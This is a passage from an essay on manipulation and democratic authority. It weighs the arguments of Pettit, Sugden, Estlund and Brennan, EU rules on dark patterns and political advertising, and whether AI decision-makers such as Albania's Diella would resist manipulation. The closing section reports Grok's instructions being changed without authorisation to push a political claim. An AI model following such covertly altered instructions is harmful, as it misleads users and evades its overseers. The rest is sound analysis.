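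Private owners of the news can do similar damage, and Bagg wants a state strong enough to break up private power before it captures the government. According to a critical review from the Independent Institute, everyone would fight to control any state power to ration access to the means of persuasion. This objection is serious because the president would want that power. But it applies less to a rule that stops anyone from owning most of the channels, which gives officials less discretion than a rule that lets them decide who may broadcast.

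### Control between elections

Even if the president's rivals could replace him, voters might have little say in what those rivals did next. Pettit (2015), in *Three Mistakes about Democracy*, illustrates the problem with a man who stands at a busy junction and waves his arms like a police officer. Some drivers follow his signals and others ignore them. He influences the traffic but doesn't control it, because the cars don't go where he wants. Schumpeter thought voters affected governments in much the same way. In *Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017), Pettit accepts that people's preferences are "too messy and too manipulable" for mass democracy to carry out a common will, but thinks people can control their government in another way.

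Citizens can contest what the government does in the courts, in the press and on the streets. Auditors, ombudsmen and electoral commissions can also contest it on their behalf. Pettit argues that as citizens debate policy over the years, they come to share some standards, and that governments then rule out many policies that would breach them. He compares the people to a cowboy who rides behind his cattle and acts only when one strays.

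This kind of control matters to Pettit because he thinks a person is unfree if she lives at someone else's mercy, even if no one interferes with her. She can be free while others restrain her, provided they do it on her terms, as when Ulysses's sailors kept him tied to the mast on his own orders. Pettit therefore tests a democracy by asking whether people who dislike a law have reason to blame it on tough luck rather than on a hostile or indifferent ruler.

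The losers of the trade referendum probably pass this test, since they had the same chance as the winners to campaign and to mislead. They can also still contest how the country leaves. The president's opponents have better grounds for resentment. Pettit says contestation presupposes freedom of information, exchange and association. An auditor's report on the clinics does little good if no channel mentions it. He also doubts that shared standards will constrain a government if lobbies can influence it by hidden or deceptive means. He makes a good case that people can control a government even when their preferences are easy to manipulate, but they can't if the government also manipulates the means by which they object.

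### Getting what one wants, when one wants it

Customers can sometimes stop buying from a firm more easily than voters can remove a government. The economist Robert Sugden defends markets for a different reason in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*. He thinks people have reason to value being able to buy anything they will pay for, when they want it. Competitive markets give them that opportunity whether or not their wants make sense. So everyone has a reason to let customers' choices direct what firms supply, including people who know their own choices are inconsistent.

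People's preferences are often inconsistent. Sugden describes a classroom experiment by Jack Knetsch in which each student in one session received a mug and could swap it for a chocolate bar, and 89% kept the mug. In another session, students received the chocolate first, and 90% kept it. Many of them must have preferred whichever item they had been given a few minutes before. Kahneman, Thaler and Sunstein treat such effects as errors, like an optical illusion in which one line looks longer than another. Anyone can check the lines with a ruler, but Sugden points out that there is no such test for whether a student really prefers mugs. If she has no settled preference, nobody can say where sound reasoning would have led her.

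Sugden supports his claim about markets with a theorem that makes almost no assumptions about preferences. According to the theorem, every group of consumers in a competitive equilibrium can make any exchange among themselves that doesn't leave one of them plainly losing money. Suppose Joe has a lamp that sells for $20, Jane has a chair that sells for $25, and they consider a straight swap. Jane would do better to sell her chair, buy a lamp and keep $5. If both sold for $20, the swap would be sensible, but each could get the same result in the shops. So the market already offers every exchange worth making, whatever people's reasons for wanting it. When people trade over several periods, the theorem applies to each period separately, so they are free to change their minds.

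Sugden isn't bothered that firms create many of the wants they satisfy. He imagines himself at an airport after a long flight, tired and bored because of a delay, when the smell of cinnamon buns makes him want one. He may not have wanted one an hour earlier and may regret it later, but he wants it now, and the firm predicted that people like him would. He regards this as a service. Finding trades that people haven't thought of is an entrepreneur's job, and it includes drawing their attention to an offer and making it attractive.

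Sugden's argument concerns persuasion without deception, and his examples are about buying rather than cancelling, so the streaming service is a harder test. By June, a subscriber wants to keep her $10 rather than pay for another month. By Sugden's standard, she should be able to do so whenever she wants, but the trap reduces her opportunity by making her wait until she can call during office hours.

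The firm might reply that she chose the contract in January. That would be a good reply for a gym that openly offers a discount to people who commit for a year, because the longer contract gives customers another option. The streaming service has a similar defence only if it explained in January how hard it would be to leave. If it let her think she could cancel with a tap, she never had the chance to refuse the contract she actually got.

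Sugden's standard is less useful for subscribers who simply forget. If cancelling took one tap, they would have every opportunity to leave, yet the firm could keep charging them for something they didn't want. His account of entrepreneurs suggests an objection that he doesn't make himself. An entrepreneur profits by getting people to notice an exchange they want, but this firm profits partly because people don't notice an exchange they would refuse.

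People also sometimes want fewer opportunities. Most of the participants who could set limits on their social media apps did so, to stop themselves from getting what they would want that evening. Sugden can say that they were buying a service, but the service works only if it denies them the app later, when they want it. They chose their own restrictions, whereas the streaming firm sets the restrictions on its subscribers. The market also can't sell students a campus without TikTok, because each student can give up only her own account. Sugden's theorem covers exchanges of ordinary goods, so it doesn't guarantee opportunities of that kind.

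None of this supports deferring to votes. Nobody can get the trade policy she wants just by wanting it and being willing to pay for it, so the case for accepting the referendum result has to rest on other reasons.

### Better than tossing a coin

The country could have settled the trade referendum by tossing a coin. No one would have had any influence on the outcome, so everyone would have had an equal say, and it would have cost much less. The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, uses this comparison to argue that fairness can't be the only reason to obey democratic decisions. He thinks people also expect voters to bring some intelligence to the question, but he doesn't think the most intelligent should therefore rule.

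1. A person may rule others only if the justification is acceptable to every qualified point of view.
2. No claim that certain people know best how to govern is acceptable to all of them.
3. Democracy is acceptable to all of them, does better than chance, and reaches better decisions than any other procedure they could all accept.
4. So democratic decisions are binding, within limits, even when they are mistaken.

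Estlund disqualifies some points of view, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, but a view doesn't have to be true to be qualified. Even if the pope knows God's will, he may not use Catholic doctrine to justify coercing atheists, who don't accept that he knows it. Estlund says to a would-be expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Most people have never consented to anyone's political authority in the way a patient consents to treatment. But Estlund thinks that authority can also exist where it would have been wrong to refuse consent, and that it would be wrong to refuse consent to a decent democracy.

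His model is the jury. A jailer who thinks a prisoner innocent may not simply let him out, because a properly conducted trial has moral force even when the jury is mistaken. It has that force partly because trials tend to convict the guilty. If juries reached their verdicts at random, the jailer would have little reason to respect them.

Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that defending democracy by what people generally accept is close to circular. He wrote that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us", provided it is true. He has a point insofar as much depends on who counts as qualified. But bad rulers also claim to know best, and people have no agreed way to tell which rulers are right.

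*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* raises another objection, that a state could reduce the power of the ignorant without declaring anyone an expert, and that no qualified point of view could reject this. That seems doubtful, since somebody still has to decide who is ignorant. *Estlund on Epistocracy* agrees that Estlund hasn't ruled out every form of rule by the knowledgeable, but gives another reason for caution. The decision procedure may affect which options are available, so a procedure that chooses less well can still get a better result if it has better options to choose from. For example, an elected parliament might be able to raise a tax that people would refuse to pay to a council of experts.

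Of all these defences, Estlund's depends most on how well people judge. He admits that an electorate of mainly selfish, uninformed voters would not have the authority he describes. But he is reluctant to conclude from surveys that voters are so bad, because many parents raise children well even though parents do poorly in quizzes about it. Some critics think it rash to rest the case for democracy on claims like these, but Michael Hannon argues in *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* that this objection fails.

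Estlund doesn't rely on the jury theorem, and expects good decisions to come mainly from discussion. Still, manipulation can make a majority fail the standard of doing better than a coin toss. In the earlier calculations, two equally effective campaigns left voters slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but a one-sided campaign could make the majority usually wrong. The standard applies to the procedure, so a single bad referendum doesn't destroy the procedure's authority, just as a single wrongful conviction doesn't destroy the authority of juries. The president, though, is like a judge who lets the jury hear only the defence, which wouldn't be a proper trial even if the defendant were innocent.

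### When the reasons fail together

If one of these reasons for deference fails, the others can still hold. Even if the half-truths left voters in the referendum no more likely to choose well than a coin toss, the losers would still have had an equal vote and could still campaign to rejoin. An incumbent's control of broadcasting is worse because it weakens several reasons at once. It makes political power less equal, hides the record on which voters might dismiss him, and stops them from hearing the objections.

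Symmetrical half-truths can do something similar if both sides leave out the same fact. If both parties hide the deficit, voters can dismiss the government, but the opposition that replaces it will have hidden the deficit too. So it isn't enough for rivals to be equally dishonest. At least one of them, or someone outside both parties, must have a reason to reveal the hidden fact and a way to reach voters.

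Even the president's re-election still has a little authority. As long as he could lose next time, his opponents have a reason to accept the count and organise for the next election instead of taking up arms. They needn't accept that voters approved of what he hid. If he bans the opposition or falsifies the count, his opponents also lose this reason to accept the result.

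## What may be done about a manipulated choice?

When people have been manipulated into a choice, someone else can overrule it, or can change the conditions in which they choose and then accept what they decide. A regulator who finds that a streaming service has made it hard to cancel could end all the subscriptions, or could order the firm to add a cancel button and let subscribers decide whether to leave. Overruling is quicker, and it works even if people never realize they were manipulated. But whoever overrules a choice has to know what people would otherwise have chosen, which is hard to find out and easy to lie about.

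### Estimating the informed vote

Brennan favours epistocracy, in which people who know more about politics have more power over the result. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he suggested several versions. A state could give extra votes to citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, or let only those citizens vote. It could also draw 10,000 citizens by lot just before an election, give them some training, and let only them vote. His "simulated oracle" comes closest to respecting everyone's wishes. All citizens vote, say which policies they support, take a short test on matters such as the unemployment rate, and give their age, income and other details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would support if it were better informed, and the government acts on the estimate.

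Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains how the estimate would work, building on research by the political scientist Scott Althaus. Like Bartels, he uses a statistical model to estimate how each voter would choose if she were fully informed, here meaning a perfect test score, but had the same background. He then averages the results. If $x_i$ is the background of voter $i$, $k^*$ is a perfect score and there are $n$ voters, informed support for the option is

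$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{support}\mid k^*,x_i).$$

Suppose 30% of retired farmers with low scores want to stay in the trade agreement, but 50% of those with perfect scores do. The model would count each retired farmer as half a vote for staying, whatever her score. It would not simply copy the opinions of the lawyers who did best on the test.

In Althaus's American data, this changed support for a policy by 6.5 percentage points on average. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to a survey of 2,194 British people with six knowledge questions. The correction raised support for remaining in the European Union in the 2016 referendum from 49.4% to 54.5%. A correction of that size would reverse a result of 51 to 49.

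But the oracle would not necessarily correct for manipulation. Brennan blames ignorance on voters' weak incentives to learn, and denies that it comes from television channels misleading them. A voter can know the unemployment rate and the finance minister's name and still not know the fact that the leaflet left out. In the country whose president controls the broadcasters, the oracle could even make things worse. If people learn the answers to such tests from the evening news, those who score best have watched the most propaganda, and the oracle would adjust everyone else's votes towards theirs.

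### Do people who pass the test vote better?

Critics of epistocracy often object that the educated tend to be richer and whiter than everyone else, and may share the biases of those groups. Brennan replies that the oracle avoids this problem because it keeps the population's demographics unchanged.

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, generalise the objection. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them can be at higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to patients who were already in danger. Similarly, political knowledge may improve anyone's judgement, yet the people who have it may judge no better than the rest. Someone who learns the candidates' positions because the wealthy people around her admire such knowledge may also pick up their prejudices. Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect better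 results from voters who pass a test, but they don't conclude that universal suffrage gives better results.

They direct this objection at rules that restrict the vote. It applies only partly to the oracle, which compares people of similar income and education. But the oracle can't adjust for differences that the survey didn't record, and neither could Bartels's estimates of informed voting. "No reason" may be too strong for questions that depend on a simple fact, but before a state overturns a majority's decision, it should have more than a plausible guess that the majority was wrong.

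Someone also has to write the test and choose the model. Ahlstrom-Vij's model holds party loyalty constant but leaves out authoritarian attitudes, because these may depend on how well informed a person is. That is reasonable, but another statistician could defend a different choice and get a different winner. An official who disliked one result could pick from plenty of other respectable models. The losing side would have less reason to accept defeat, because very few people can check a regression, while anyone who can count can check ballots, as Chile's opposition did in 1988.

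Brennan suggests using an existing exam, such as the American citizenship test, or letting voters choose the test democratically. He admits that any epistocracy would face abuse, and expects it, like democracy, to work better in Denmark than in Venezuela. That is a fair reply if the complaint is that voters are ignorant, but if they are being manipulated, the remedy would work worst where people most need it. A president who controls the broadcasters would want to control the exam too, and could use them to persuade viewers to vote for the version he preferred.

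### Laundering and purifying preferences

In "Laundering Preferences" (1986), the political philosopher Robert Goodin proposed filtering what people want rather than what they know. He argued that a society need not act on every preference people express. It may refuse to count a wish to see a minority humiliated, for example, because that wish conflicts with the respect for people that makes us count their preferences in the first place. He also thought that people launder some of their own preferences. Someone who has to defend a policy in public can't just say that he dislikes his neighbours, so he has to look for a reason they might accept.

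Laundering by others deals poorly with manipulation, since manipulated preferences are often decent ones. The voter who believed the half-truth wants to protect her job, and nobody would exclude that preference. An official who discards her vote anyway does so because of her beliefs about trade, and Goodin's argument gives him no authority over those. Laundering by the voters themselves is more promising, because a voter who has to state her reasons aloud may notice what is wrong with them.

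Behavioural economists look for mistakes in people's choices rather than malicious influence on them. Many of them think that people have true preferences but make errors that keep them from acting on those preferences, and that researchers can recover the preferences by removing the errors. One method is to ignore choices made in conditions that invite mistakes, such as when someone signs a contract in a hurry. Another is to measure the size of an error and subtract it. Allcott and colleagues used a similar method to estimate how much self-control problems add to people's use of social media.

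Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" in a 2016 article, borrowing the term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They object that it assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, who knows what she wants and is prevented from getting it only by the person's psychology. Consider a cafeteria where people tend to take whatever is at the front, whether cake or fruit. Thaler and Sunstein would ask what a customer would choose with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that such a customer might still want the cake more when she sees it first. This wouldn't be an error of reasoning, because her desire for cake didn't come from reasoning. In that case, an economist who reports a truer preference has supplied it himself, because she has none.

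This is a good objection where people's tastes depend on the context, but it doesn't apply to every mistake. The subscriber who has forgotten that she is paying, or the voter who has never heard that the clinics closed, is missing a fact, and we can find out what she wants by telling her that fact and asking again. She can correct an economist's estimate of her preference only if he asks her, and asking her makes the estimate mostly unnecessary.

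### Manipulating voters for their own good

A government could also answer manipulation with manipulation. Suppose ministers think that morality requires them to admit refugees from a war next door, but know that an honest appeal will lose the coming referendum. They get the public broadcaster to show only refugees who have found work, and they hold back a report on crowded schools until after the vote. The policy passes and saves thousands of lives.

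If the policy was right, its benefits count in favour of what the ministers did. Most people think it right to trick a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and more lives are at stake here. But the ministers can't say that the public authorised the policy, because they controlled what voters knew and probably changed the result. They also made it harder for anyone to discover their mistakes, and they might have been wrong about the schools even if they were right about the refugees. When the report comes out, people who would have accepted the cost may turn against the refugees because the government hid it. The next government will also inherit a broadcaster that is used to taking government instructions.

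If refugees have a right to safety that no majority may refuse, the ministers could have said so and admitted them under the constitution or a treaty, without a referendum. That would also overrule the voters, but openly, so opponents could challenge the decision in court or campaign to replace the government. Overruling voters openly therefore damages legitimacy less than manipulating them into approval. Perhaps a lie would still be justified if it were the only way to prevent a massacre, but the resulting vote would not be a democratic decision.

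### Voting again

Romania has overruled an election without substituting anyone else's judgement for the voters'. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly led the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest.

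A new vote returns the decision to the people whose choice was in doubt, so it avoids many of the problems with an oracle. But the authorities barred Georgescu from standing again, so people who had freely preferred him could no longer vote for him. The court also didn't determine how many votes the campaign had changed. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, and not on the basis of secret intelligence alone. If suspicion were enough to annul a vote, every loser would allege manipulation, and in the trade referendum the allegation would be true whichever side lost.

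### A right not to be manipulated

The alternative to overruling choices is to protect them from manipulation beforehand. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, argues for a moral right not to be manipulated on two grounds. The first, which is Kantian, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and takes away their control over their own lives. The second, which concerns only welfare, is that manipulation replaces the choice of a person who knows her own situation with the choice of an outsider who doesn't.

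The welfare argument repeats Mill's point about self-knowledge, so it applies better to subscriptions than to tariffs. The dignity argument applies equally to both. It also counts against well-meaning ministers who manipulate voters, because they treat voters as obstacles even when the policy is good.

A legal right not to be manipulated is more difficult, because people who design websites or write leaflets need to know in advance what the law forbids, and nobody has a definition that covers all manipulation. Sunstein would start by banning only the most egregious cases, including some that aren't fraud. He compares them to theft, and the comparison fits a firm that charges people for something they tried to cancel.

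A vote isn't property in the same sense, and a court that punished misleading campaigns would have to decide which omitted facts mattered. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. If the state may not punish a lie about a medal, it could hardly punish a true but one-sided leaflet about trade. Other countries protect speech less strictly, but they also face the question of who decides which omissions matter.

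### Cancel buttons and dark patterns

Rules about shopping can avoid most of these problems, because legislators can ban particular designs. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the EU's main law on unfair selling, which dates from 2005. According to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026), firms would have to make cancelling a subscription at least as easy as signing up, get a customer's express agreement before turning a free trial into a paid contract, and remind customers before a contract renews automatically.

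These rules would end the streaming service's telephone calls. The reminders would also help subscribers who are free to leave but have forgotten that they subscribe. The regulator wouldn't have to decide how much television people should watch.

The draft also forbids online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" (quoted in EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under older consumer and privacy laws. The new ban would apply to every trader with a website or an app. Because it depends on a design's likely effects, a regulator wouldn't need to prove what the designer intended. A court could also order a firm to hand over evidence of how a design works and affects customers, and could hold a refusal against the firm.

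Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that the draft Act treats continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects. This would include spending another half-hour on an app at night, even though no money changes hands. But for adults, the draft only requires firms to let people switch off features such as automatic play. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that this leaves too much of the work to users. She is probably right about the default, since few people will look for a switch deep in a menu. If firms had to ask each new user once, with two plain buttons, whether to turn these features on, users would still make the decision themselves, and much more easily.

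In early December 2026, the proposed Digital Fairness Act still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure, and it would apply only a year after coming into force (Kennedy van der Laan, *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Before the proposal was published, Apple, Google and TikTok all told the Commission that existing law was enough, according to Goutbeek's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025). American experience with subscriptions suggests otherwise. The FTC needed years of litigation to get Amazon to add a clear button for declining Prime. In 2024 it also wrote a general rule that cancelling must be as simple as joining, but a court struck the rule down on procedural grounds in July 2025. Mondaq's *New York City’s Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) reports that about thirty states now have their own versions, that New York City's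 took effect in October 2026, and that the FTC has restarted its rulemaking.

### Political advertising and AI

The EU has been more cautious about political messages, and mostly regulates who pays for them and how they reach people. Since October 2025 its regulation on political advertising has required each paid advertisement to carry a label identifying who paid for it and the vote it concerns. A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if they provided it for that purpose and explicitly agreed, and it may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or health. Sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote.

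The label doesn't require anyone to judge whether an advertisement is true. It makes it harder for sponsors to hide, which protects the shortcut that Californians used when they voted on car insurance. But an advertisement with an honest label can still contain half-truths.

Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political advertisements in the EU, and complained that the rules were unworkable or unclear. Since such advertisements change few votes, this probably made little difference to most elections. But it can hurt a new party or small charity that relied on cheap online advertisements more than a well-known incumbent who is often on the news. Ordinary posts are also still allowed, and a campaign can pay people to post without saying so, which breaks the rules but is harder to detect.

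Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, and lead her to a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion need not be the system's objective, so the ban can also cover software that finds a manipulative design by trial and error. But the requirement of significant harm excludes a great deal. A chatbot that drains a confused man's savings would clearly meet it, but one that moves a voter with a misleading statistic would not, because she suffers no significant harm that a court could measure, even if the chatbot talks to a million others like her and decides the referendum.

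### Giving people the means to judge

Bans remove some bad influences but don't give voters the information they need. Deliberative assemblies try to give it to a random sample of citizens. In September 2019, researchers led by James Fishkin brought 523 registered American voters to Texas for America in One Room, a long weekend of deliberation. The participants read briefing papers that experts from both parties had checked, discussed five issues in small groups with a moderator, and questioned specialists and politicians. They and a control group of 844 people who stayed at home answered the same survey.

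Participants' opinions changed substantially, often away from their own party's position. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants also felt much warmer towards the other party's supporters. About a year later, they still voted differently from the control group.

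Ahlstrom-Vij doubts that a weekend like this produces informed citizens, because it takes more than a few days to acquire the habits and background knowledge of someone who has followed politics for years. That matters if the aim is to replace the electorate with experts. But to undo a half-truth, people need only the missing fact, someone to argue the other side, and enough time to think, and the weekend roughly provides these.

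But most people don't take part in an assembly. If 500 members decided for ten million people, everyone else would lose their equal say, and a manipulator would have only 500 people to influence. Ireland found a better arrangement, in which an assembly made a recommendation and the public then voted. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge heard evidence on abortion over five weekends, and 64% of the members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons. The government then held a referendum on removing the constitutional ban, and 66% voted for removal. Voters who didn't trust politicians could take guidance from people like themselves who had heard both sides, and they remained free to ignore it.

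Christiano's proposal to make workers harder to fool by giving them more power at work would reach far more people. A little experimental evidence supports a similar idea. Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2020) randomly assigned work groups in a Chinese factory and an American university to hold a twenty-minute meeting each week for six weeks, in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed their problems and goals. A month later, these workers were less deferential to authority and more willing to take part in political decisions than colleagues who had held their usual meetings. But less deferential workers aren't necessarily better informed, and they can still believe a misleading leaflet. Christiano's reform would also take decades, and its supporters would first have to win elections against the people with the most to spend on campaigns. Still, if it worked, it would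 protect people even against methods that regulators haven't thought of yet.

### When the government is the manipulator

All these rules need someone to enforce them. The Commission can fine a streaming service because its members don't depend on the service for their jobs. But the president's media regulator depends on him, so a law against misleading the public would give him another weapon. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets any minister order a correction to a statement that he considers false. Within weeks of the law taking effect, the first orders went to critics of the government, including an opposition party. The recipients could appeal to a court, but opposition politicians have no power to order corrections to ministers' statements.

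Some protection can come from outside the country. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires public broadcasters in the EU to be independent and governments to disclose what they spend on media advertising. If a member state ignores these rules, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges no single government can dismiss. Such cases take years, and a country outside such a union has no equivalent protection.

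Inside a country, it helps to write rules that are hard to bend. A ban on misleading broadcasts requires someone to judge what is misleading, and the president will try to appoint that person. Anyone with a clock can check a rule that gives the opposition fifteen minutes of television a night. If the president cuts the programme short, every viewer can see it, and many will wonder what he didn't want them to hear. Rules of this kind leave the opposition free to spread half-truths too, but they would have let it tell the rest of the country about the clinics.

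## Would AI systems that decide in people's place escape the manipulators?

An AI decision-maker is an AI system with authority to decide in place of voters or officials. The idea is attractive because a president can promote a friendly regulator or frighten an honest one, but he can't offer an AI system money or threaten its family. Under step (5) of the argument against deference, decisions should go to a decider who is less open to manipulation than the public, on the assumption that an AI system would be one. No country has yet given such a system real power, though Albania has given one a minister's title.

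### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians find services on a government website. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister and promised that it would remove corruption from public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts. "Diella never sleeps, she doesn't need to be paid, she has no personal interests," he said, as quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* Rama calls Albania a nation of cousins, in which everyone knows somebody. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports his argument that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, and his assurance that Diella would not make final decisions.

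Diella, Albania's virtual minister, seems to have made hardly any decisions so far. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was technically still a chatbot in February. In September the head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that officials had barely finished drafting the technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026).

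Meanwhile, prosecutors were investigating AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that nobody had been indicted as of August 2026 and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. There is no sign that anyone misused Diella itself. But if the allegations are true, the people in charge of Diella were doing what it was supposed to prevent.

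Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that put Rama in charge of setting up the virtual minister. The court refused in October 2026, but in its reasons, published in November, it held that Diella is a platform without legal personality, that nobody had appointed it to the cabinet, and that a technological tool cannot transfer or replace a public power, as 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) reports. The official who holds the power is responsible for whatever he does with the tool. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also wanted officials to be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that its data are being manipulated.

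Later that month Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand and that the process would "not be closed off on Diella's screen". Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that under the new plan AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a file on each business so that firms needn't gather the same papers for every bid. This clerical work is probably a better use of the technology than a cabinet post.

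### Candidates and habits

Voters have had a few chances to choose an AI system and have shown little interest. In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He won 327 of about 11,000 votes in the primary. The same year the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British parliament as "AI Steve", a chatbot that would collect policy ideas from constituents, and received 179 votes. In Japan, a small party called Path to Rebirth, which had won no seats under its human leader, announced in September 2025 that an AI system would lead it. A doctoral student became the nominal leader. The party said the system would decide matters such as how to share out resources, but not what political positions members should take.

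OpenAI, whose model Miller was using, took action against his chatbot during the campaign because the company's rules forbid political campaigning. That was reasonable as a company policy, but if the chatbot had been acting as mayor of Cheyenne, it would have been odd for a company's rules to remove it from office.

Harari expects authority to pass to algorithms without any election. In *Homo Deus* (2016), he describes how an algorithm could go from oracle to agent to sovereign, using the navigation app Waze as an example. As an oracle, the app shows a driver which road is faster, and she decides whether to take it. As an agent, it drives the car to the destination she chooses. If everyone uses the app, it can't send them all down the empty road, because the road would fill up. It might show that road to only half of them, and it would then be acting as a sovereign, deciding how to distribute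 the traffic.

Something like the first stage has reached politics. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. His remark caused a public row, though asking for a second opinion is not the same as deferring to it.

Harari is probably right that habit will do more than campaigns like Miller's. But a driver's habit rests on good feedback, since she finds out within the hour whether she is late. Someone who asks an AI system how to vote, or a minister who asks it which budget to adopt, may never find out whether the advice was good. The danger is that people who learn to trust these systems on questions where they can check the answers will also trust them on questions where they can't.

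### Checking a bid and choosing a goal

The case for letting AI systems decide is strongest in routine administration. A system can read every bid for a public contract in full. Nobody can pressure it by threatening to dismiss it, and it has no relatives to favor. It may also treat similar cases more consistently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company where two underwriters pricing the same policy typically differed by 55%. The managers had expected about 10%.

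Brazil's federal audit court has for years used a program called Alice to scan new tenders for signs of irregularities and alert human auditors, who decide what to do. The court can therefore use the program's capacity without giving it any authority, and a false alarm wastes only a few hours of an auditor's time.

Consistency also has a drawback. If ten officials each misread a rule in their own way, some firms lose and others gain, whereas a single system's misreading hurts the same firms every time. Language models can also be less consistent than one would expect of software, and their answers may change when someone rewords a question or reorders the options.

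Choosing public goals is a different task. Suppose two firms bid to build a rural clinic. One would build it cheaply beside the motorway, and the other would charge a fifth more to put it in the village, where old people could walk to it. A system can check that both bids are complete and calculate patients' travel times. It can also rank the bids once somebody has decided how much a shorter journey is worth, but that decision is political, and more computing power doesn't settle it. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no established science determines which goal a governing system should pursue, and that a single measurable goal leaves out much that people care about.

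A corrupt official who could no longer influence the scoring would also turn to the goals. He could write the specification so that only his cousin's firm can meet it, and even a perfectly impartial system would then award that firm the contract. Impartial scoring would also not stop someone from frightening rival bidders away. Prosecutors in Albania suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against AKSHI's tenders.

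### What people say they would accept

The public seems to draw a similar line. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About seven in ten accepted some role for it in searching for fraud in government benefit claims, but about six in ten wanted it to have no role in deciding how to govern the country.

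Other surveys have found more support, partly because they asked different questions. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans favoured reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to respondents' data. Anyone who just wanted fewer politicians had a reason to say yes, and the question left out who would write the algorithm.

Leaving that out may matter a great deal. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, surveyed people in dozens of countries. The participants were recruited online, so they were probably more at ease with technology than most people. They expressed more trust in AI chatbots than in their elected representatives, but less trust in the companies that make the chatbots. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a company can change its chatbot's behaviour overnight. Respondents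 may just have meant that chatbots had been more useful to them lately than their representatives.

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) studied legitimacy instead of trust, in an experiment in Germany on ways of setting the European Union's budget. Participants rated a procedure in which AI decided alone as less legitimate than the existing one. When politicians decided with AI's help, participants rated the process and its results about as legitimate as the existing ones. All these answers concern imaginary systems, and people might think differently after living under a real one.

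### Is it harder to manipulate?

Step (5) works only if an AI decision-maker is harder to manipulate than the public. It is immune to some methods that work on people, such as bribes and threats, but it has weaknesses of its own.

Whoever runs an AI system can change its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the results were absurd. An instruction to score bids from one region two points lower would have been much harder to notice.

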